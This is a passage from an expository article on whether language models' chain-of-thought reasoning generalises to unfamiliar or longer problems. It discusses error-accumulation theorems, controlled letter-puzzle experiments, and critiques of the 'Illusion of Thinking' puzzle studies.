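The factor in front of the sum depends on the number of tokens per step, not on the number of steps. But the sum has T terms, so the limit still grows with the length of the solution. Liang and colleagues construct a task on which the real error grows in the same way.

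The limit is also loose. Suppose each step has 20 tokens and an average loss of 0.0001. The chance of at least one wrong step is at most 2.9% for 10 steps and 14% for 50. If the average loss is 0.001, the limit is 29% for 10 steps and 144% for 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The theorem is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting a real model's score.

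A second result concerns the amount of training data. We can't observe the true average losses Rᵢ, only the losses on n training examples for each step. An average over n examples is typically off by about 1/√n. If we treated the T steps separately, these discrepancies could add up to T/√n. But the same model carries out every step, so we can pool all nT examples. The average discrepancy is then around 1/√(nT), and the total over T steps is around √(T/n).

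With T = 100 steps and n = 10,000 examples per step, T/√n is 1 and √(T/n) is 0.1, ignoring constants. Liang and colleagues use another construction to show that the square-root rate cannot be improved in general. This rate covers only the error from limited data, not the mistakes that the best available model would still make. It also assumes that the number of examples per step stays fixed as steps are added. If a developer instead divides a fixed total of N examples among the steps, the error from limited data becomes T/√N, which grows in proportion to T.

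### What if the steps are unfamiliar too?

The theorem requires each step to be in distribution, which is stricter than it sounds because a step includes the state that the model reads before it. For example, a model that learned addition from short, tidy sums may have to add two numbers at the end of two pages of working, and that state may be unfamiliar even though the operation is not.

Liang and colleagues extend the theorem to this case in a corollary. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of examples the model trained on for step i, and Dᵢ the distribution of states and correct next steps in the target problems. The limit on the error then gains a penalty for each step:

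disc(Dᵢ, Qᵢ) = the largest possible value of |loss on Dᵢ − loss on Qᵢ|, over all the predictors that the training could have produced.

The T penalties add up, and their sum is multiplied by B · k / log 2. One unfamiliar step adds a single penalty, while something that affects every step, such as an unusual notation, adds T of them. On this account, a change of style throughout a long solution could do more damage than one new operation in the middle, although the corollary gives only an upper limit and doesn't show that the damage will occur.

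The penalty is a worst case over many predictors, most of which nobody would use. If the training data has no text about wumpuses, for example, then strictly speaking no state that mentions one is in distribution, and the limit may be too high to be informative. Yet most of InstructGPT's single steps with invented words were valid. So the theorem explains why new combinations of known steps can work, but not why models can apply a known step to new words. The evidence that they can comes from experiments. GPT-4's trouble with base-9 addition fits the corollary better, because writing out the columns can't help much if the model is unreliable at adding a single column in base 9.

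Each state must also contain everything that the next step needs. In the theorem's set-up, the model has a window of fixed length, and the oldest k tokens drop out whenever it writes k new ones. If "7 × 26" drops out by the time the model has written 140, nothing in the window shows that 7 × 6 is still to do. The working must therefore record the remaining tasks as well as the results so far. In an experiment that the next section describes, Liang and colleagues removed this record from the written steps, and average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. Current models usually have room for the whole problem and all of their working, so they're less likely to lose information in this way, but a step can still go wrong if the working leaves out something that the step needs.

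The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning or methods that search through several possible solutions, both of which matter for current reasoning models. It also compares the model's text with a single correct solution, so a different but equally valid step counts as a mistake.

### How small mistakes add up

If a model gets each step wrong with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, then the chance of getting all T steps right is (1 − p)ᵀ.

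| Mistakes per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right thus fails almost 40% of problems with 50 steps. The table also shows that reducing the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises success on 100-step problems from 37% to 90%, so an improvement that is barely visible on short problems can look like a new ability on long ones.

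Both assumptions can fail. Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since some problems are harder than others. A model might make no mistakes on nine problems out of ten but get 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, but it would solve 90% of 50-step problems, not the 61% expected if mistakes were independent. We therefore can't reliably work out a model's success on long problems from its average error rate per step.

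The other assumption is that mistakes are permanent. Suppose instead that the model notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes before they affect later steps. The effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and success on 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. But if the model also changes 1% of its correct steps into wrong ones, the effective error rate rises to about 1.2% and success falls to 55%, which is worse than not checking. Self-correction therefore helps only if the model can tell its mistakes from its correct steps.

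Recognising a mistake is a skill that the model has to learn. The training examples in Liang and colleagues' set-up all start from correct states, so none of them shows what to do after a wrong step. A few demonstrations may not fill this gap, since demonstrations that included wrong turns and recoveries barely helped InstructGPT. Later reasoning models do check and revise their work (discussed in a later section), so the simple formula is probably too pessimistic for them.

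### When steps make the answer worse

So far, the comparison has been between short and long chains of thought. Zhang and colleagues ask when a chain of thought does more harm than good. In their analysis, a "chain rule" decides what the next question is, given all the earlier questions and answers, and the model only has to answer it. They show that the expected error of the final answer is at most the sum of two terms:

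- The oracle-trajectory risk is the model's error on the last question when all the earlier answers were correct. For 7 × 26, this is its error on 140 + 42.
- The trajectory-mismatch risk is the difference between the model's answer to the last question it actually reaches and its answer to the last question it should have reached.

If the model writes 7 × 2 = 15 and makes no other mistake, it adds 150 and 42 and answers 192. It would have added 140 and 42 correctly, so the oracle-trajectory risk is zero here and the whole error of 10 comes from the mismatch.

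The oracle-trajectory risk reflects the benefit of writing steps, because the last question can be much closer to the training data than the original one. The mismatch adds risk. Steps are certain to help if this added risk is smaller than the reduction in risk from ending on an easier question, but otherwise they may hurt.

The mismatch can cause the largest error the scoring allows, even for a very good model. Zhang and colleagues call a function stable if a small change in its input changes its output by no more than a fixed multiple. They prove that the mismatch is controlled only if the model, the chain rule and the measure of error are all stable. If any one is unstable, the final answer can have the maximum error even when the oracle-trajectory risk is zero and all of the model's answers are arbitrarily close to the truth.

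In one of these cases, the second question depends on whether the first answer is exactly zero. The correct answer is zero, but the model's answer is very slightly different, so the chain moves on to an unrelated question. Arguments that branch on an exact result, such as whether one number divides another, can fail in the same way. In this case and another of the three in the proof, the model would have got the original question right if it had answered directly, but with the steps it gave the worst possible answer.

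If all three are stable, the mismatch is at most ½ · λ · φ · δ · α · d. Here d is the largest gap between any of the model's answers and the correct one, and λ, φ and δ are the stability multiples of the error measure, the model and the chain rule. The factor α describes how mistakes build up over K steps. When φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, it is

α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻².

The product φδ makes a very large difference:

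| φδ | α for 11 steps | α for 21 steps | Growth with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Levels off |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | In proportion |
| 1.5 | 113 | about 6,650 | Exponential |

When φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, the formula for α is different and growth can be exponential even if φδ is small. The model then reduces differences between questions, but the chain rule magnifies them from one question to the next.

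Exponential growth is consistent with the limit from Liang and colleagues, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the steps are equally difficult. Liang and colleagues cap the loss and limit the chance of any mistake, while Zhang and colleagues measure how far the answer is from the truth. When the model wrote 15 instead of 14, multiplying by ten turned an error of 1 into an error of 10. The chance of any mistake is the better guide for a test that marks answers as right or wrong, because the size of the error doesn't affect the mark.

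Zhang and colleagues assume that a suitable chain rule is already available when the model answers. A real model usually has to select the next step itself, and most of InstructGPT's failed proofs first went wrong in that selection.

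## What happens when researchers control everything a model has seen?

Researchers can test whether a model reasons beyond its training data by generating all of that data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with puzzles about strings of letters in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their models failed nearly every test on unfamiliar puzzles. However, the models had trained on so few kinds of puzzle that many of the failures have a simpler explanation, and models trained on a wider range of short chains have solved much longer ones. The 2026 version of the paper, which first appeared in 2025, adds a third operation and tests on pretrained models.

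### Two operations on strings of letters

DataAlchemy, the test environment, has two basic operations. The shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. The rotation moves the first letter to the end of the string. Each puzzle consists of a string and a short program, such as "shift, then rotate". The model's chain of thought gives the string after the first operation and names the remaining operation. The model then writes the final string as its answer.

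| Program | Start | After the first operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, then rotate | APPLE | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Rotate, then shift | APPLE | PPLEA | CCYRN |

Both orders give CCYRN, because the shift changes a letter in the same way wherever it stands. Only the intermediate strings differ.

Zhao and colleagues mostly used strings of four letters, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976, and programs of two operations, of which there are just four. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on some of the programs and tested them on others. A full chain counted as correct only if every letter of the intermediate string and of the answer was right. Here are the results for "shift, then shift":

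| Programs in the training data | What is new in the test | Full chains exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Shift–shift | Nothing | 100% |
| Shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | The combination | 0.01% |
| Shift–rotate | The shift as second operation | 0% |
| Rotate–rotate | The shift itself | 0% |

No model or person could have passed the last test except by luck, because the puzzle names an operation that never appeared in training and doesn't explain what it does to the letters. But when GPT-4 had to add in base 9 or play the altered card game, the prompt explained the new rule. The second row is the important one because training had included both operations in both positions.

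### Right steps with a wrong answer

A model trained on every program except "shift, then shift" got the intermediate string right in 100% of the test puzzles, but the final answer right in only 0.01%. Given AAAD, it correctly wrote NNNQ and noted that a shift remained. It then rotated the string instead of shifting it, and answered NNQN rather than AAAD. The scores were the same when "rotate, then rotate" was the missing program.

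Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model copies the most similar pattern from its training. That seems right, but the training data gave the model little reason to do anything else. Two rules fit all three programs it had seen:

- Carry out each operation as named.
- After a shift, always rotate. After a rotation, carry out the operation named.

In the training data, a shift as the first operation was always followed by a rotation, so the two rules always gave the same answer. They give different answers only for the missing program, where the model's answer to AAAD fits the second rule. The 0.01% figure fits it too. Rotating a string has the same effect as shifting it only for strings like ANAN, which alternate between two letters 13 places apart in the alphabet. There are 26 of these, or 0.006% of all four-letter strings, which rounds to 0.01%. So the model may well have applied the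 wrong rule to every puzzle.

A person would prefer the first rule because it is simpler and because an instruction normally means the same thing wherever it appears. Training on three programs with written steps did not teach these models that preference. This is good evidence about the effects of such training, but much weaker evidence about models that have learned from millions of different instructions.

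A model can also reach the right answer through wrong intermediate steps. One trained only on "shift, then rotate" and tested on "rotate, then shift" got 0% of the intermediate strings right and 100% of the answers. Given APPLE, such a model would write NCCYR instead of PPLEA as the intermediate string and still finish with CCYRN. It applied the operations in the order it was trained on, and the answer was right because these two operations give the same result in either order. In the 2026 version, Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with a third operation, for which the order does matter. A model trained on the rotation and the new operation in one order, then tested on the reverse order, got 0% of both the steps and the answers right.

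Fine-tuning on a 0.00015 share of the data for an unseen program was generally enough for the models to start solving it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly enlarges the region covered by the model's training data. But if the data for one program covers all four-letter strings, that share is about 69 puzzles, which leaves more than 450,000 that the model has never seen and so can't have memorised. For a new combination, the more natural explanation is that the model could already carry out both operations and needed a few examples to discard the wrong rule about when to use them. Quick learning of a wholly new operation is also easy to explain, because 69 puzzles contain 276 letters, or about ten of each letter of the alphabet.

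### New letters, other lengths and noise

Models trained on the letters A to M and tested on N to Z got no chains right. The failure was partly unavoidable for the shift, because a model trained from scratch doesn't know alphabetical order. It must learn the shift as 26 separate facts, and the training data may leave out the ones it needs. The rotation requires no such facts, so the failure there is stronger evidence of poor generalisation. One model, asked to rotate NNNQ, wrote AACE. Exact matches also fell to zero when every letter was familiar but the arrangement was new, and missing information can't explain that result.

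Models did just as badly on the length tests. Those trained only on four-letter strings got 0% right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. When one model had to shift and then rotate IGLLQ, it gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Padding the training inputs with blanks to a fixed length didn't help. Joining several strings and cutting the result into segments did, presumably because the model was then trained on text of different lengths.

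Models trained on two-step programs could not solve one-step or three-step programs. In one example, the task was a single shift of AABD, which gives NNOQ. The model wrote a jumble of eight letters ending in NNOQ, then answered AABD, which is what two shifts would produce. It had reached the right answer but kept going because every problem in its training data had two steps.

For the format tests, Zhao and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens into the puzzle, deleted tokens or replaced them, each with a set probability. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and insertions did the most damage. But most of this is not a style shift, because it changes the problem itself. If we delete a letter from the string or an operation from the program, we get a different puzzle, and if we replace a letter with a meaningless token, the original can no longer be recovered. Changes to the rest of the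 prompt, which come closest to a change of style, rarely affected the results. So the experiment gives little support to the idea that reasoning is brittle to wording. (The section on rewording looks at format effects in deployed models.)

The overall pattern was the same at different levels of sampling randomness and model sizes. Larger models did better on puzzles close to the training data, but they failed in the same way on more distant ones.

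### An upper limit on error cannot predict failure

Zhao and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem. Suppose the loss on a problem is always between 0 and B, and the model has trained on n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Here Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test problems, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

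Take B = 1, a training error of zero and so many examples that the last term vanishes. If Δ = 0.1, the test error is at most 0.2, which is informative. If Δ = 0.5, the limit is 1, but no loss can exceed 1 anyway. The theorem therefore tells us nothing once the distance reaches one half. When a test uses only programs that never occur in the training data, Δ is 1 and the limit is twice the largest possible error. (A sharper version of the inequality would drop the factor of 2, but it would be just as uninformative at Δ = 1.)

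Even a tight upper limit on error couldn't show that models fail, because a model that solves every unfamiliar problem also satisfies it. Predicting failure would require a lower limit.

The 2025 version has a second theorem, and this one is meant to predict failure. It gives each problem a novelty score, with points for new letters, new operations and a new order of operations. Above a threshold, the chance of a correct chain is supposed to fall exponentially with the score. However, the proof assumes that every new feature multiplies the chance of success by some factor below 1. If each new feature halves the chance, two features leave a quarter and three leave an eighth, so the exponential fall just restates the assumption. The threshold also fails to separate slightly novel problems from very novel ones. It equals the logarithm of the success rate on familiar problems divided by a positive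 constant, and the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so any problem with a positive novelty score is past it.

### Is shifting letters reasoning at all?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objected to the sweeping conclusions of the 2025 version, but not to toy models in themselves.

He thinks the model was far too small. By his count it had about 600,000 parameters, and he doubts that even GPT-3.5 was capable enough to serve as the basis of a reasoning model. The later version partly addresses this objection by testing 3-billion-parameter models, which also failed, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. But those models had also trained only on letter puzzles, so they could learn only what the three programs contained, whatever their size.

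Goedecke also argues that the task is computation, because the model follows a fixed procedure. He takes reasoning to mean choosing between several options, and notes that reasoning models constantly change direction, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried". A DataAlchemy chain allows neither. This is a fair criticism of the experiment's scope, since choosing between valid steps was InstructGPT's main difficulty. It is less convincing as a defence of the models, because almost any longer argument involves carrying out known steps in a new order, and a model that can't do that won't get far even if it chooses well.

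His third complaint is that nobody compared the models with people. Human experts rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and often reason badly outside their field, so failing on unfamiliar problems doesn't mean the reasoning is fake. This works against the general claim that chain of thought is a mirage, because that claim needs some account of what real reasoning would look like. It doesn't excuse the models' particular failure, because anyone who has learned to shift letters can surely shift them twice. However, a person brings years of other experience to the puzzle, which Zhao and colleagues withheld from their models.

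### The same puzzles for pretrained models

In the 2026 version, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter puzzles. Both scored 100% on familiar programs. On new combinations of known operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% of the chains right and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. After training on two-step programs, neither solved any one-step programs, and on three-step programs they scored 0% and 0.26%. With 5% noise in the prompt, accuracy fell to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. Zhao and colleagues infer that the small models' failures carry over to real ones.

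That inference depends on what the fine-tuning did. It ran for 24,000 training steps of 128 examples each, or about 3.1 million examples. If they all came from one program, that would be enough to cover every possible four-letter string nearly seven times. A model that always writes two steps after this much training on problems with exactly two steps is doing what it was trained to do. The test therefore shows that narrow fine-tuning, such as training on one kind of worked solution, can produce narrow behaviour even in a model with broad pretraining.

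The experiment doesn't show what the models could do before fine-tuning. A more relevant test would have been to explain the shift and the rotation in ordinary words in the prompt, then ask the untuned models to do "shift, then shift". If they had failed, the result would count against chain of thought in pretrained models generally.

### Short chains that did generalise

Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment to test their theorem about composing familiar steps. Their benchmark, Atom-Task, uses strings made from six Greek letters and five operations. Reverse turns the string around, Substitute swaps letters in fixed pairs (α with β, γ with δ, ε with ω), Duplicate writes every letter twice, Deduplicate removes consecutive repeats, and Rotate moves the first letter to the end. For example, "Duplicate, Reverse, Substitute" turns αγ into ααγγ, then γγαα, then δδββ. At each step, the model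 writes the current string, the new string and the remaining operations.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 steps, either as 5,000 one-step problems, as 1,666 three-step problems or as a mixture of three-step and five-step problems. The five-step problems never used more than two different operations. They also trained other models on the same problems without the intermediate steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 new problems of each length, averaged over three training runs.

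| Training problems | Steps written? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Yes | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| One-step | No | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Three-step | Yes | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| Three-step | No | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |
| Three- and five-step | Yes | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| Three- and five-step | No | 51 | 27 | 12 | 6 |

A model trained only on three-step problems thus solved 79% of problems three times as long. Five operations allow 5⁹, or nearly two million, nine-step programs, so the model can't have learned them one by one. Its training data contained no nine-step programs, so the distance Δ in Zhao and colleagues' theorem is 1, as it is for the models that scored zero.

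The first row is the closest match to the step tests in DataAlchemy. After training on single operations, Qwen3-4B solved 92% of three-step problems. Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family, solved 0.26% of three-step letter puzzles after training on two-step ones.

Liang and colleagues also tested new combinations more directly by keeping one operation out of all the multi-step training problems, so that it appeared in training only by itself. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% (with Duplicate kept out) and 87% (with Reverse). If the test programs were drawn evenly, only about 13% would lack the missing operation, so most of the successes must have included it. With Rotate kept out, the model solved 80% of nine-step problems when it wrote steps and 10% when it did not.

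The model needed relatively little training data. With a tenth of the three-step problems, or about 167 of them, it reached 92% accuracy on three steps and 59% on seven. The main results came from prompts with one worked example, and removing it lowered seven-step accuracy from 89% to 83%, so the example helped but can't explain the success. When Liang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training steps by deleting or scrambling two of the four items in each, seven-step accuracy did not drop.

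### School mathematics

Liang and colleagues used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, in their second set of experiments. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of worked solutions. To test distribution shift, they selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in their keywords, number of steps or size of answer.

| Fine-tuning | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
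|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
| Random problems, with steps | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Random problems, answers only | 8.2% | 19.4% |
| Problems with different keywords, with steps | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Problems with different numbers of steps, with steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Problems with different sizes of answer, with steps | 38.7% | 79.1% |

The three selections made almost no difference, but this result is less impressive because the shifts were small. Liang and colleagues describe MetaMathQA and GSM8K as belonging to the same family. Their measure of a new topic compares a problem's keywords with only the 20 most common ones in GSM8K, so an ordinary problem could score as unusual. Qwen2.5-3B also solved 64% of the test before this training, so it must have learned most of what it needed earlier. The fall to 19% after training on answers alone is more interesting, because it shows how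 much the model's ability depended on writing out steps and how easily fine-tuning can suppress that habit.

### Why did one experiment fail and the other succeed?

The two experiments on strings look alike but differ in several respects:

| | DataAlchemy | Atom-Task |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained from scratch, or pretrained with 8 or 14 billion parameters | Pretrained, 4 billion parameters |
| Operations | Two, later three | Five |
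| Programs in training | At most three, all with two steps, in the main tests | Up to 125 with three steps, and in some sets one or five |
| State tracking | Current string and remaining operation | Current string and all remaining operations |
| Fine-tuning of pretrained models | About 3.1 million examples | About 5,000 problems or fewer, three times each |
| Main score | Every letter of the chain and answer | Accuracy |

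Scoring can't explain the gap. Scoring only the final answers would have raised accuracy on "rotate, then shift" from 0% to 100%, but the model that had to shift twice would still have scored 0.01%. State tracking doesn't explain the gap either, although it helps with long problems. The chain records the remaining operations in both set-ups, and the model that failed on AAAD had recorded them correctly.

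Pretraining is an obvious possible explanation. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data surely included code and instructions for reversing and rotating lists, but nobody knows how many combinations of these operations it contained. In Atom-Task, "out of distribution" therefore means only outside the fine-tuning data, whereas Zhao and colleagues knew everything their small models had been trained on. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B were also pretrained and still failed on the letter puzzles.

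That leaves the variety and the amount of fine-tuning. If the 1,666 three-step problems were spread evenly over the 125 possible programs, the model saw each program about 13 times, and saw every operation preceded and followed by different ones. A rule like "after a shift, always rotate" would often have failed. The model also saw only about 5,000 problems during fine-tuning, about 1/600 as many as the pretrained models in DataAlchemy saw, so it was more likely to keep its earlier habits.

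Variety is probably more important than pretraining, since a lack of it also explains the failures of the models trained from scratch. Controlling the training data doesn't by itself cause failure, because the small transformers that Prystawski and colleagues trained from scratch did combine familiar steps, which appeared in many different samples. To separate the effects of variety and pretraining, researchers could train a model from scratch on Atom-Task, or fine-tune Qwen3-14B on a few thousand letter puzzles with dozens of different programs.

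## Does reasoning survive when problems get longer?

Reasoning models can follow a known procedure for hundreds of steps, and in one simple task for more than two thousand, but in most tests their accuracy falls once a problem is long enough. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), gives the best-known evidence for such a limit. Critics found real faults in its experiments, but later studies reproduced the central result on one of its puzzles. The remaining disagreement is mostly about why accuracy falls.

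Length is a separate test because a problem can be longer without being unfamiliar in any other way. Someone who can solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs can use the same method for ten, though it takes many more moves. As a problem gets longer, a language model has more chances to make a mistake, and it has to pick out the relevant facts from a growing amount of its own text.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

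The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N discs of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To get the whole stack to the third peg:

1. Move the top N − 1 discs to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
3. Move the other N − 1 discs on top of it.

Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution with N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves: 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

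Shojaee and colleagues used this puzzle and three others:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | About N = 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for N = 3 | Mostly N = 3 |
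| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to N | By N = 30 |

They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and if one was illegal, the whole answer counted as wrong.

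On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. As puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Adding a solution method to the prompt did not stop accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping from collapsing at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This is surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, because the method fixes every move. But the method for Checker Jumping was to try each possible move and go back when stuck, so a model given those instructions still had to search for the solution. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can follow a procedure.

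### Which objections survived?

In a comment titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. (He credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) He makes three main objections.

The first explanation is that long solutions run into the output limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not for 13. Models also sometimes stopped listing moves and remarked that the pattern continues. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and the limit is even less able to explain where the errors occurred. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so moves, only about 1,000 tokens into the list. Stopping early doesn't explain these errors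 either, because it leaves the list incomplete rather than producing an illegal move.

The second objection is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and the original experiments counted failure on these puzzles against the models. The revised paper leaves out the unsolvable puzzles. The objection doesn't explain why most of the models already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

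Lawsen's third objection is that models succeed when they are allowed to write a program. He asked several models to write a Lua function that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out themselves. The program is also a textbook example that they had very probably seen in training. If someone only wants the answer, running a program removes the problem of length, as long as a program can do every step.

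Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested two of these objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts per puzzle. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position already reached, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at about eight discs and above, which is good evidence against the output limit as the main cause. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the model's reasoning is limited, because eight discs still need 255 correct moves, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would finish without an error only 8% of the time.

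The River Crossing results were very different once the tests included only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people, even on the three-pair puzzle that most of the earlier models had failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution for 100 pairs is long but repeats the same two crossings. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

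### Is a sudden collapse a sign of missing reasoning?

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the test to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again report that performance drops abruptly, often by more than 50%, when puzzles exceed a certain size. They interpret this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, because they expect a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually.

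That test is unreliable, especially for the Tower of Hanoi. A model that follows the algorithm but gets one move in a thousand wrong would solve 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, avoided the doubling by always using ten discs and asking only for the first c moves. They also numbered the discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave a simple rule for every move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became much less accurate as c grew.

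Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They suppose that each use of attention is slightly off and that these errors add up over a long text. Nothing visible happens until the total crosses a threshold, at which point the model writes a wrong token. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the noise rate, and q, the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

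accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²)).

The table compares this curve with a constant, independent chance of error at every step. Both are set to 50% accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant chance of error | Accumulating noise (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

The right-hand column stays near 100% and then falls steeply, a pattern people have called a collapse, even though the procedure is the same at every length. Raju and Netrapalli found that curves of this kind fit almost all of their eight tasks well, and much better than a constant error rate did. A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention noise is the cause, but it shows that we can't tell from a sharp drop whether a model has a procedure.

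The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit when the prompt imposed one digit-by-digit method, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, its errors on ordinary addition came from its choice of method as well as from noise.

On other tasks, accuracy falls steadily as problems get longer. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on problems of 5 to 50 steps and found that accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor per step. In one of its three domains, Claude kept 98.7% of its accuracy with each step and solved 55% of problems with 50 steps. In another domain, Claude made its first error after 4.3 steps on average, and changing the prompt did not help.

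### How far has the limit moved?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning at all. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number between −99 and 99. The model receives a list of words and has to add up their numbers, so one step means looking up a word and adding its number to the total. They searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

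| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not complete more than six steps. This addition task is easier than a puzzle of the same length because a model can add the numbers in any order or in batches, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position before it.

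In a second experiment, the models received one word at a time and reported the running total over many turns. Those that answered without a chain of thought became less accurate as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, even when the conversation was the same length. The largest models were almost perfect after 100 turns with an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3's reasoning versions did not get worse, possibly because the software removes their earlier chains of thought from the conversation.

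In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B", with random names. Most models scored close to 100% even at the greatest length, but the correct answer was always "True", so a model could get full marks without following the chain. When they added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, the models without reasoning training scored almost zero. The prompt hadn't explained that a contradiction called for that answer, so the low scores don't prove that those models were guessing, but they leave it unclear whether the high scores show that simple deduction survives longer chains. PrOntoQA was a stricter test because it required a written proof.

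### Telling the causes apart

A model might fail on a long problem for three main reasons: small errors accumulate, the answer reaches a length limit, or the model never learned the procedure. An experiment can distinguish these causes by varying how much work each answer requires and whether the prompt explains the method.

| Change to the test | If slips accumulate | If text runs out | If the procedure is missing |
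|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, restarting from the current position | Long puzzles still fail | Success | Failure |
| One move per answer, with repeated votes on each move | Success | Success | Failure |
| Method explained in the prompt | Little change | Little change | Success, if the model can follow it |

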